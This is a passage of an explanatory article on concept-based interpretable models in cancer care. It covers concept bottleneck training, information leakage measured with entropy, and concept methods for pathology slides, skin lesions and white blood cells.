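# Concept-based interpretable models in cancer care: information leakage and the cost of transparency in accuracy

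## Concept-based models and the cancer decisions they support

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that ties its prediction to internal values meant to represent concepts, which are features a human expert can name and judge. In cancer care, a concept might be "high tumour grade" on a microscope slide, and the prediction might be a diagnosis, a risk or a choice of treatment. The best-known design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), computes its prediction only from its predicted concepts. A doctor can therefore read the concepts, change one they disagree with and see the new prediction. Restricting the model to named concepts lowers accuracy on some tasks, and a trained model's concept values sometimes carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

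A concept-based model could, for example, help doctors decide whether a patient needs systemic therapy. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms defines this as treatment with substances that travel through the bloodstream and affect cells all over the body. Chemotherapy is a familiar example.

Doctors weigh several kinds of evidence before they recommend a treatment. In a biopsy, they remove all or part of a tumour so that a pathologist can study the tissue under a microscope. The pathologist reads grade directly from this tissue. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and the National Cancer Institute's *Tumor Grade* page explains that more abnormal cells tend to grow and spread faster. Stage describes how large the tumour is and how far the cancer has spread. Metastasis is spread to distant parts of the body, and doctors usually need scans to find it.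 It is the "M" in the TNM system (tumour, node, metastasis), which the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Staging* page describes. A biomarker is a measurable property of the tumour or the patient, such as a protein in the cancer cells, that helps doctors predict the course of the disease or the effect of a drug.

Real decisions combine more factors than these. *Guidance for Canadian Breast Cancer Practice* (Sehdev, Joy and colleagues, 2026) covers the most common type of early breast cancer, in which the tumour has hormone receptors but no excess of the protein HER2. Treatment is based on hormone-blocking drugs, which are a systemic therapy, and the harder question is who should also have chemotherapy. Patients whose tumours have low grade, strong hormone receptors and few dividing cells often do very well on hormone-blocking drugs alone. High grade, a raised level of Ki-67 (a protein found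 in dividing cells) or a high score on a gene test suggests a higher risk of recurrence and a possible benefit from chemotherapy. The decision also depends on the lymph nodes, menopausal status and the patient's preferences. A single yes-or-no question about systemic therapy simplifies all this, but it is enough to show how two kinds of model differ.

### From image to recommendation

A black-box model goes from input to label with no human-readable step between them. Its developers might train it on digital scans of biopsy slides from past patients, each paired with the treatment decision. Given a new slide, the model outputs a number, such as an 80% probability that the patient needs systemic therapy. An oncologist who doubts that number can only accept or ignore it. She cannot check whether the model got the tumor's grade wrong, because it has no value for grade that she could look up.

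A CBM splits the same computation into two parts. The concept encoder g turns the image x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and the task head f turns those concepts into the final prediction ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the recommendation only through the concepts. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "high grade" and 0.3 for "many dividing cells", and the head turns these scores into the same 80% probability. A pathologist examines the slide and finds that the cells are low grade and the high score came from a damaged strip of tissue. She changes 0.9 to 0, and the head recomputes its answer, perhaps to 25%. Replacing a predicted concept with a value supplied by a person is called an intervention.

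The scores in this example are soft concepts, which the encoder passes on as probabilities or other continuous values. A model can instead round each score and pass on hard concepts, which are either yes or no. The two versions may look alike to the pathologist, since 0.9 and "yes" both indicate high grade, but the head receives a finer-grained value in the soft version.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named the design and studied it on bird photographs and knee X-rays. Image researchers had already used models that predicted attributes first and then labels in 2009, but neural networks trained to go straight from image to label later became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert such a network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's value. In the knee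 task, the model used the X-ray to predict ten radiologist-graded findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used those findings to predict how severe the arthritis was.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction of arthritis because swelling is good evidence of the disease, but reducing the swelling would not necessarily treat the arthritis. Similarly, changing "high grade" to "low grade" in a cancer model shows how the recommendation depends on that score, but not what would happen to a patient whose tumour really changed.

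*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) also describes interventions as a way to give a model hints, in addition to correcting it. A radiologist who already knows that an X-ray shows a bone spur can give the model that fact at the start in a shared vocabulary, which would be very hard to do by altering pixels.

### Three ways to train the model

Each example used to train a CBM contains an input x, the true concepts c and the true label y. Developers measure the model's mistakes with a loss, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the truth. Lc is the loss on the concepts, and Ly is the loss on the final task. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what each part of the model is trained to minimise.

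| Scheme | Concept encoder g | Task head f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises Lc(g(x), c) | minimises Ly(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
| Sequential | minimises Lc(g(x), c), then stays fixed | minimises Ly(f(g(x)), y), using the predicted concepts |
| Joint | trained together with f | both minimise Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Lc(g(x), c) |

In independent training, the head learns from true concept values, but in use it receives the encoder's predictions, which can contain errors. This method has an advantage when a doctor supplies true values, because the head was trained on them. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the head on the encoder's predictions. If the encoder tends to give borderline tumours a grade score of 0.6, the head can learn what that score usually means for treatment.

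In joint training, the task loss also changes the encoder. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. Suppose a patient's grade score is badly wrong, with a concept loss of 2, but the treatment prediction is nearly right, with a task loss of 0.1. At λ = 1 the total loss is 2.1, almost all of it from the concept, so training strongly favors correcting the grade score. At λ = 0.01 the total is 0.12, and the wrong grade adds only 0.02. As λ approaches zero, the concept loss drops out and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high. This was 1 for the knee dataset and 0.01 for the bird dataset, so λ has to be chosen separately for each dataset.

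All three schemes need experts to label concepts for the training cases, though not for new patients, and in medicine those labels are expensive. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tests a method that uses fewer labels on breast masses and calcifications in mammograms and on lung nodules. Its model combines a small number of labelled cases with prior knowledge of how concepts relate to each diagnosis. This knowledge also sets the starting values of the task head. With labels on at most 20% of cases, the model recognised concepts better on average than a comparable standard CBM, and its diagnostic performance stayed close to that of a black-box model. The gain in concept recognition came mainly from the head's starting values.

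### Explanations added after training

Most explanation methods in pathology start from a trained black-box model. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common version, computes the map from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the model's internal signals. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It divides a prediction among the input features according to each feature's average contribution when features are added in different orders.

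These tools can expose gross errors. As *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes, a pathologist can check whether the map for a high-risk prediction highlights poorly differentiated tumour cells or, more worryingly, a tissue fold or scanner artefact. But even when the map covers the tumour, the model may have responded to the shape of the nuclei, to immune cells or to the strength of the stain. Covering the highlighted region and rerunning the model can show that the region matters to the prediction, but not which of its properties matters. SHAP has a related limitation, because a contribution from an unnamed numerical feature gives a pathologist little information. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) therefore advise reserving it for models whose inputs already have a biological meaning, such as cell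 densities or gland counts.

Another approach is to look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple predictors that estimate a concept from a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68 on the concepts' own grading scale, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the birds, the probe got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, nobody knows how to edit the model's internal signals so that one concept changes and everything else stays the same. If a network instead predicts concepts and treatment in parallel from the same image, changing the predicted grade does not change the recommended treatment, because the treatment output does not depend on the concept output.

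In a CBM, the grade score shown on the screen is the same number that enters the task head, so the explanation is part of the calculation. However, the number may not represent grade, or it may also carry other information.

### Why doctors might want to correct a finding

Pathologists already reason with named concepts. Innani and colleagues give gland formation, immune infiltration and variation in the size and shape of nuclei as examples, and contrast them with the pixels that a saliency map scores. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* similarly criticises SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one prediction) because their mathematical explanations rarely match the way oncologists reason. A pathologist can recognise a wrong grade score at once and correct it by looking at the slide again, but she may have no basis for judging an 80% probability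 of needing therapy, because it depends on evidence outside her specialty.

That division of labour resembles ordinary cancer care, where a pathologist, a radiologist and an oncologist each contribute findings to a shared decision. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* that AI systems that mimic this collaboration can improve trust in high-risk medicine. Contestability, which Innani and colleagues define as the ability to inspect, challenge and override a model's output, also bears on responsibility. In their example, a pathologist rejects a suggested grade for a prostate tumour, records the disagreement and triggers a review.

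Patients seem to want human oversight of AI. In a survey reported in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, 84% of respondents chose the continued involvement of healthcare professionals as something that would make AI more acceptable. A hospital could provide that oversight without a concept-based model, but the article also argues that oversight means little unless the oncologist can see and judge how the system reached its recommendation.

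Not everyone accepts that step. Innani and colleagues report a consensus on AI-based biomarkers from 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The experts classed performance, generalisability and reliable reference labels as essential, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, a tool that gives reproducible results and has performed well in clinical trials can be used without an explanation of each prediction. Doctors have long used drugs on similar terms. The case for concepts is strongest where a doctor can check the intermediate finding, as with grade on a slide, and weaker where the finding is as hard to verify as the final answer.

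### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing what a concept score ought to carry with what it does carry requires a unit of information. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its result is usually easy to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

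Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and an assistant calls out the result. If the assistant is always right, no uncertainty remains, and the call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the assistant calls at random, the call carries 0 bits. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so the call carries 0.53 bits.

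Calls from an assistant who is always wrong also carry 1 bit of information about the coin, because a listener can reverse every call. Mutual information measures how well one variable predicts another, whether or not the labels are correct. It is also symmetric, so the call and the coin carry the same amount of information about each other.

### An invented biopsy example

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts that include tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on metastasis, which the biopsy concepts do not record. In a simplified, invented version of this case, half of the patients have high-grade tumours, half have metastases, and the two are independent. A patient needs systemic therapy if either is present.

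| Grade | Metastasis | Share of patients | Needs systemic therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 25% | No |
| Low | Yes | 25% | Yes |
| High | No | 25% | Yes |
| High | Yes | 25% | Yes |

The model receives only the biopsy image, and its only named concept is "high grade". We assume that the image carries some trace of metastasis, perhaps a faint pattern in the tissue that no pathologist has named. Whether real slides contain such a trace would have to be tested, and the answer may differ from one cancer to another.

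Three-quarters of the patients need therapy, which gives the therapy label an entropy of 0.81 bits. All high-grade patients need therapy, so their label is certain. Among low-grade patients, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty because half of them have metastases. Averaged over both groups, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain after the grade is known, all due to metastasis. True grade therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about therapy.

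A concept set is complete if it contains everything in the input that matters for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. Grade alone is incomplete here because the trace in the image still helps to predict therapy among low-grade patients. The image can add at most half a bit, and only if it reveals every metastasis. If the image held no trace, grade would count as complete, even though the model would still miss patients with metastases. Completeness is judged against the image, which may lack facts the doctor needs.

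The example also treats grade and metastasis as independent, although they are usually related in real patients because high-grade tumours tend to spread faster. Independence simplifies the arithmetic because true grade then carries zero bits about metastasis, and any information about metastasis in a predicted grade score is information leakage.

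## Building concept models for tissue slides

The encoder in the biopsy example turns one image into one grade score. A whole-slide image, the digital scan of a complete microscope slide, can contain more than a billion pixels, so developers cut it into small pieces, score each piece and then combine the scores.

### From a scan to a prediction

Software first cuts the tissue into square tiles. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) use tiles of 256 by 256 pixels at 20× magnification, with an average of 12,040 tiles per slide. Each tile is roughly an eighth of a millimetre wide. It shows the shape of individual nuclei but often not a whole gland, so tile size limits which concepts a model can score.

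A pathology foundation model then converts each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is a large network trained on a huge collection of tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels, so that tiles with similar tissue get similar embeddings. An embedding may have 1,536 numbers, none of which has a name. A black-box model predicts the slide's label directly from these embeddings.

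A concept-based model adds a step that scores each tile for each named concept, such as 0.9 for "necrosis" (dead tissue). Somebody has to choose the concepts and decide what a high score means. Pathologists can do this by labelling images, programmers can write formulas that measure cells, and a model trained on captioned images can learn a term's meaning from the captions.

The tile scores must then become a prediction for the whole slide. Hospitals record diagnoses for slides or patients and not for tiles, and a slide labelled "lobular carcinoma" also contains fat and normal tissue. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) deals with this by treating the slide as a bag of tiles and training on the bag's label alone. In the common attention-based version, a small network gives each tile a weight aᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the slide's score is the weighted average of the tile scores sᵢ:

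s = Σ aᵢ sᵢ

If three tiles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "high grade", the slide scores 0.79 with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but 0.25 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A pathologist could agree with all three tile scores and still dispute the slide's score, because the weights come from training on the diagnosis and nobody has defined what "high grade" means for a whole slide. The average also ignores position, so immune cells packed along the edge of a tumour can give the same result as the same number scattered through it. Lazard and colleagues accept that their models cannot represent how concepts are arranged across a slide.

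Finally, the task head multiplies each slide-level score by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Some systems instead pool the embeddings first, then detect concepts in the pooled embedding.

### Labels from pathologists

The most direct way to define a concept is to have pathologists mark it on images. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) did this for GleasonXAI, a model described in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. Gleason grading sorts prostate tumours into patterns, now numbered 3 to 5, by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The concepts are the features pathologists use to recognise each pattern, such as "poorly formed glands" for pattern 4. The team started from a published description of the grading system, divided it into separate features with help from a specialist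 in urological pathology, and revised the wording after discussing it with nine such specialists.

The study involved 54 pathologists from ten countries. The final dataset has 1,015 images of tissue microarray cores, which are small tissue samples mounted together on one slide. Three pathologists outlined and named the features in each core. Mittmann and colleagues chose cores over whole slides because pathologists can annotate cores more easily and reliably. GleasonXAI gives every pixel a probability for each feature, so it needs no learned weighting of tiles.

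The pathologists often disagreed about individual features, and the training method keeps that disagreement. If two of them mark an area as "poorly formed glands" and the third marks it as "individual glands", the model's targets for those pixels are two-thirds and one-third. The usual alternative is to train on the majority vote. Mittmann and colleagues compared the two methods with the Dice score, which measures how well a predicted area A overlaps an annotated area B:

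Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A score of 1 means perfect overlap. Models trained on the features with the same standard loss averaged 0.625 across the Gleason patterns with shared labels and 0.168 with majority votes.

The model calculates the probability of each Gleason pattern by adding the probabilities of the features that belong to it. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5 for poorly formed glands (pattern 4), 0.1 for glomeruloid glands (glands with a tuft of cells inside, also pattern 4) and 0.4 for individual glands (pattern 3). Pattern 4 then gets 0.6 and pattern 3 gets 0.4. This step has no learned weights, and a pathologist can check it by addition.

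On the test cores, GleasonXAI had a Dice score of 0.713 for the Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for models trained directly on the patterns. These are averages over three training runs, and the test set was just 15% of the cores, so the scores suggest only that using concepts did not reduce accuracy here. Pathologists define the patterns by the same features that the model uses as concepts, so the concept set is nearly complete by construction. That makes this task more favourable to concept models than predicting whether a patient will respond to a drug, for which no such definition exists.

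The model predicted features less reliably than patterns. Among the features it predicted, the share of correctly labelled pixels ranged from 44.4% for poorly formed glands to 73.8% for individual glands. It never ranked three rare features as the most likely label, including comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a group of tumour cells), which pathologists need to judge a patient's risk. The Gleason pattern and the final grade can still be right when the features given as the reason for them are wrong. For example, at least one annotator had labelled 55% of the comedonecrosis pixels as solid groups of tumour cells, which also belong to pattern 5, so confusing the two leaves the sum unchanged.

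Mittmann and colleagues also applied GleasonXAI directly to whole slides. The first results were promising, but the model's precision for pattern 5 needed improvement.

### Measurements of cells and tissue

Software can measure some properties of tissue without new labels from pathologists. *SI-MIL* (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing network to outline the nuclei in each tile and sort them into five types. Formulas then compute the size, shape, texture and staining intensity of the nuclei, how tightly they cluster, and how the types mix.

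Researchers defined these concepts by choosing formulas, and only some match what a pathologist would name. "Dark nuclei" is a familiar finding, but the skewness of nuclear intensity, which describes whether a few nuclei are much darker or paler than the rest, is harder to judge by eye. A pathologist could point out that the software has mistaken immune cells for tumour cells, but could hardly supply the correct skewness.

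SI-MIL has two branches. One is an ordinary attention-based model that works on embeddings and selects the 20 tiles with the highest weights. The other receives only the measurements from those 20 tiles and makes the prediction:

ŷ = ψ(Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ βⱼ Mᵢⱼ + b)

Here Mᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in tile i, and wⱼ is a learned weight that stays the same for all slides. The factor βⱼ, between 0 and 1, sets how much feature j counts for a given slide. The constant b shifts the total, and ψ converts it into a probability. The two branches train together, with a penalty when their predictions differ. The penalty pushes the first branch towards tiles whose measurements and embeddings both separate the classes.

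Kapse and colleagues tested the model on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. The tasks were to distinguish two types of lung cancer, distinguish ductal from lobular breast cancer, and identify colorectal cancers with a high density of mutations. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

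| Model | Lung, 936 slides | Breast, 910 slides | Colorectal, 320 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box on embeddings | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.897 |
| Measurements without help from embeddings | 0.837 | 0.914 | 0.720 |
| Measurements from tiles selected by a finished black box | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.862 |
| SI-MIL | 0.941 | 0.968 | 0.910 |

SI-MIL scored nearly as high as the black box on lung and breast cancer and slightly higher on the much smaller colorectal set. Using the measurements without embeddings gave far lower scores. In lung and colorectal cancer, using a black box to select the tiles recovered most of the lost accuracy.

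Using embeddings to select tiles makes SI-MIL less transparent than its equation suggests. Kapse and colleagues argue that the embeddings only guide this selection and leave the prediction interpretable, and every term in the sum does contain a named measurement. But unnamed numbers determine which 20 tiles out of thousands supply those measurements, and a nonlinear network computes new βⱼ for each slide. A pathologist can see how much nuclear size contributed to a prediction, but not why the model did not select a different part of the tumour.

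A pathologist also rated the ten most influential features on each of 20 breast slides, judging 44.5% highly relevant to the diagnosis, 28.3% moderately relevant and 27.2% not relevant. The ratings do not cover how accurately the features were measured, though Kapse and colleagues suspect that misclassified nuclei explain some of the irrelevant ones.

### Text descriptions and image-language models

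When no formula measures a concept, a pathologist can describe it in words. An image-language model has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. A developer can therefore type "clear cytoplasm" and compare the phrase's embedding with any tile's, without collecting new labels.

Lazard and colleagues built a list of 989 such terms from the captions of Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million image-caption pairs that draws on educational videos in which pathologists describe what they see. They used a large language model to remove diagnoses such as "carcinoma" so that the answer could not appear among the concepts. Although the vocabulary comes from pathologists, no pathologist decided when a tile should score high for a term.

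Similarity can become a concept score in two ways. The dense method gives every tile a score for all 989 terms, based on the angle between the two embeddings. The sparse method looks for a short list of terms whose embeddings add up to something close to the tile's embedding z:

minimise ‖Cx − z‖² + 2λ Σ xₖ, with every xₖ ≥ 0

The columns of C are the embeddings of the terms, and xₖ is the amount of term k. The penalty λ pushes most of these amounts to zero. If a tile contains dead tissue, "necrosis" and several related terms may all get high dense scores. In the sparse version, once "necrosis" accounts for that part of the embedding, a near-synonym adds little, so its amount falls to zero. Lazard and colleagues set λ so that about 25 terms remained.

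They put both kinds of score into a model with the same two branches as SI-MIL and tested whether the concepts behind its predictions matched known pathology. The test covers seven tasks in six organs and 11 classes of tumour, each with a reference description taken from the literature and checked by a pathologist. A language model turns the most influential concepts for a class into a short text and compares it with the reference. The resulting F1 score combines the share of the text's claims that are correct with the share of reference features it contains. A pathologist also graded 47 of the texts, and these grades had a correlation of 0.87 with the automatic scores.

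Dense scores produced an average F1 of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping only the 25 highest dense scores raised the average F1 to 0.31, and the sparse method reached 0.47. Lazard and colleagues attribute the failure of the dense scores to related terms that rise and fall together, which lets the classifier draw information from terms that do not describe the tissue.

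This result applies to a long, general list of terms. Earlier systems used dense scores with a few dozen terms that researchers had picked for one task, and the experiment did not test that combination. The sparse method was also less accurate than the dense method at scoring individual concepts on representative tiles, so a better description of a class of tumours can come with worse scores on the tile that a pathologist is checking.

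The sparse model averaged an AUC of 0.90 across the seven tasks, compared with 0.96 for a black box. This loss is larger than for GleasonXAI or SI-MIL, but the tasks and data differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the three sources of concepts.

### Concepts read out of a trained classifier

In their main method, SCOPE, Lazard and colleagues look for concepts in a classifier that has already been trained, as was done with the linear probes on the knee X-rays. They train an attention-based classifier on tile embeddings from an image-language model, pool these into one embedding for the whole slide, and apply the sparse method to it. The descriptions were about as good as those from scoring each tile, with an F1 of 0.50. The sparse calculation took 5.5 milliseconds per slide, compared with an estimated 66.5 seconds per slide when done tile by tile.

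Since the classifier's last step is linear, its output splits into parts:

log-odds = Σₖ uₖ (cₖ · w) + ρ + b

The classifier converts the log-odds into a probability, with 0 corresponding to 50%. Here uₖ is the amount of concept k on the slide, cₖ · w measures how strongly that concept pushes the classifier towards the class, and b is a constant. The residual ρ is the part of the classifier's output that the named concepts do not account for.

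Such a read-out does not constrain the prediction, as the residual shows. Suppose that on an invented brain tumour slide the named concepts contribute 1.5, the residual contributes 0.9 and b is −0.4. The log-odds are then 2.0, so the probability of the tumour type is 88%. The largest contribution, 1.0, comes from "perinuclear halo", a clear ring around the nucleus. If a pathologist finds no halos on the slide, she can delete the concept from the explanation, but the prediction stays at 88% because the classifier computed it from the pooled embedding, not from the list of concepts. Subtracting 1.0 by hand would not reliably correct the prediction either, because the residual may contain unnamed evidence from the same misread tissue.

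Lazard and colleagues turn SCOPE into a concept bottleneck by deleting ρ. In the invented case, the deletion alone lowers the predicted probability from 88% to 75% (log-odds 1.1). Rejecting the halo now changes the prediction too, lowering it to 52% (log-odds 0.1). Because deleting ρ shifts the probabilities, this version needs recalibration before a hospital could apply a fixed cut-off. It still ranked patients well, with an average AUC of 0.93, three points below the best black box.

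Even this bottleneck guarantees only that the prediction depends on the listed amounts. The sparse method chooses the amounts that best rebuild the embedding, without using pathologists' labels to match them to the tissue. When Lazard and colleagues replaced the image-language model in SCOPE with two others, the classifiers' AUC stayed above 0.86, but the F1 score of the descriptions fell from 0.50 to 0.27 and 0.22. A pathologist who reviewed the errors often found concepts that do not belong in the organ being examined. The model's embeddings for "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", a type of abnormal skin cell, were almost identical.

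In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) derive concepts from a trained classifier instead of starting with a list. They study human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes some head and neck cancers. Patients with HPV-positive tumours tend to live longer, but pathologists cannot reliably recognise these tumours on routine slides and need extra laboratory tests. Qin and colleagues trained an attention-based classifier on 106 slides from 102 TCGA patients, then sorted the tiles into ten groups according to the classifier's internal signals. The groups were named afterwards, and clinicians who reviewed typical tiles confirmed the identity of five: basaloid tumour (sheets of small, dark cells), keratinising tumour (cells that produce the protein keratin), inflammatory cells and two kinds of stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour.

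As pathologists would expect, HPV-positive slides contained more of the basaloid group and HPV-negative slides more of the keratinising group. Patients who survived also had more basaloid tissue, although the classifier's training included no survival data. When SCOPE was applied to the same question, its descriptions of HPV-positive cases also included basaloid tumour and many immune cells, along with more specific features that neither study has confirmed.

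To test how much information the groups keep, Qin and colleagues reduced each slide to ten numbers, the share of its tiles in each group, and used a simple rule to predict HPV status from them. The AUC was 0.889, or 0.843 in a version that gives more weight to the tiles the classifier relied on, compared with 0.863 for the original classifier. Each round of testing had about ten patients, so the results varied too much to rank the three. Survival predictions from the same ten numbers were somewhat worse than the original classifier's, at 0.785 and 0.766 against 0.840.

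The ten-number rule is a separate predictor from the classifier, so moving a tile to another group can change the rule's answer but not the classifier's. The two can have similar AUCs and still disagree on individual patients, or agree for different reasons. The groups are also based on features the classifier learned in order to detect HPV, so two tiles that look equally basaloid to a clinician could land in different groups because of some other trace of the virus.

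Innani and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature influences the model's prediction and whether the explanation agrees with what pathologists know. The F1 scores for SCOPE and the clinicians' review of CLEAR-HPV address the second question. An explanation can agree with pathologists' knowledge even when the classifier relied on something else in the slide.

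## Building concept models for skin images, blood cells and gene data

An image of a single mole or blood cell is small enough for a neural network to process whole. The concept encoder scores it once, so the model doesn't need to divide it into tiles or learn weights for combining them. Concept labels are harder to obtain, since many medical image collections include only diagnoses. Gene data also have no image to re-examine, so a doctor who doubts a concept score has to find other evidence.

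### Attributes of skin lesions

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows colours and structures just below the skin's surface. HAM10000 (HAM10K) is a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic images in seven diagnostic groups, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles. According to *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025), doctors confirmed the diagnoses through microscopic examination of tissue, follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy, which images living skin. The paper also treats age as a confounder. Melanoma occurs mostly in older patients, and older skin can look different, so a network may detect age from the image and use it to predict the diagnosis.

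The images have no concept labels, as *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) points out, so developers must get the concepts elsewhere. In that study, the concepts came from a collection that experts had labelled for the seven-point checklist, a scoring rule for suspected melanoma. Three major signs, such as a blue-white veil over part of the lesion, score 2 points each, and four minor signs, such as irregular streaks, score 1 point each. A total of 3 or more suggests melanoma, so a lesion with a veil and irregular streaks reaches the threshold. The checklist is a small task head with fixed weights, whereas a concept model usually learns its weights.

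To transfer the concepts, the developers took 50 images with and 50 images without each of 12 attributes. For each attribute, they looked for a direction in the network's internal signals that separates the two groups. A HAM10000 image gets a high score for "blue-white veil" if its signals lie far along the direction for that attribute. This saves much labelling, but measuring how often the transferred scores are correct would require expert labels for HAM10000.

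*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses three image collections with expert labels. Derm7pt has labels for the seven-point checklist. PH2 has expert-labeled criteria for 200 images, but only 40 show melanomas, so a sign present in a tenth of melanomas would appear in about four of them. The third collection, from a 2018 competition, has outlines of each attribute. The study converts every outline into a yes-or-no label for the whole image, which discards the attribute's size and position.

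Text descriptions, which need no labels, also work on skin images. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports a score of 81.0 on HAM10000 for a model with text concepts, slightly below the 82.5 for a linear classifier without them. Some of the concepts are odd, however. The five that the filter ranked highest include two almost identical descriptions of a dark lesion with irregular borders. Another is "nose, ears, lips, and hands", which a close-up of a mole rarely shows, so a dermatologist could not sensibly correct its score.

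A concept can also have a plausible name that doesn't match where the evidence came from. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method that breaks a classifier's signals into named concepts and locates each one on the image. On HAM10000, most concepts fell on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, with basal cell carcinoma the main exception. Dermatologists give more weight to the structures inside the lesion. A score that follows a mole's outline may help predict melanoma, but a dermatologist who looks for the named structure inside the mole would be checking different evidence from what the score used.

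Many studies then choose how to group the seven diagnoses as benign or malignant. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) follows an earlier scheme that puts basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads, in the benign group. A concept model trained on these labels would learn to lower the probability of malignancy when it detects the features of this cancer. If a dermatologist correctly added a feature the model had missed, the prediction would move further towards "benign". Her correction would make the prediction worse even if every concept score were free of leakage, because the task label is wrong.

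Developers also have to decide how many attributes to include. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged four public datasets into SkinLex, which has 20,411 records and 48 attributes. They removed attributes step by step, repeating the procedure on resampled data, to find which ones the diagnosis did not need. A fairly small but varied set was enough to sort cases into nine broad groups. Fewer attributes would mean less labelling and fewer scores for a doctor to check. However, telling an early melanoma from an unusual mole may depend on attributes that this broad sorting did not need.

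### Blood cells and a pathologist's ranking

Even with good labels, a task head learns how much weight to give each concept, and it can rely on concepts that a specialist would ignore. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Pang, Ke and colleagues tried to prevent this in a model that classifies white blood cells. The model predicts 11 concepts, such as nucleus shape and granule colour, and uses them to classify the cell as one of five types. It does not diagnose leukaemia, but the method could apply to that task too.

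Most of these concepts have more than two values. The cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, can be light blue, purple-blue or blue, and the encoder gives each colour a probability, for example 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A pathologist looked at 50 images, ten of each cell type, and rated each concept's importance as high, middle or low. Red granules, for instance, are a key sign of an eosinophil, while the shape of the cell is of little use in identifying one.

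Pang and colleagues measure how much the model itself relies on a concept by deleting it. They replace the values of concept l with zeros and record how far the probability of class k moves:

ΔYₖₗ = |ŷₖ − ŷₖ(ĉₗ → 0)|

Training then minimises the usual losses plus a penalty for disagreeing with the pathologist:

L = φ Lc + Ly + λ (Σ_low ΔYₖₗ + Σ_high |1 − ΔYₖₗ|)

The weights φ and λ set how much the concept loss and the penalty count. Suppose the model gives a cell a 90% probability of being an eosinophil, and deleting granule colour lowers this to 50%, so ΔY is 0.4. Since granule colour ranks high, its penalty for this class is 0.6, and training pushes the model to depend on it more. If deleting cell shape, a low-ranked concept, lowers the probability only to 89%, its penalty is 0.01. Middle-ranked concepts add no penalty.

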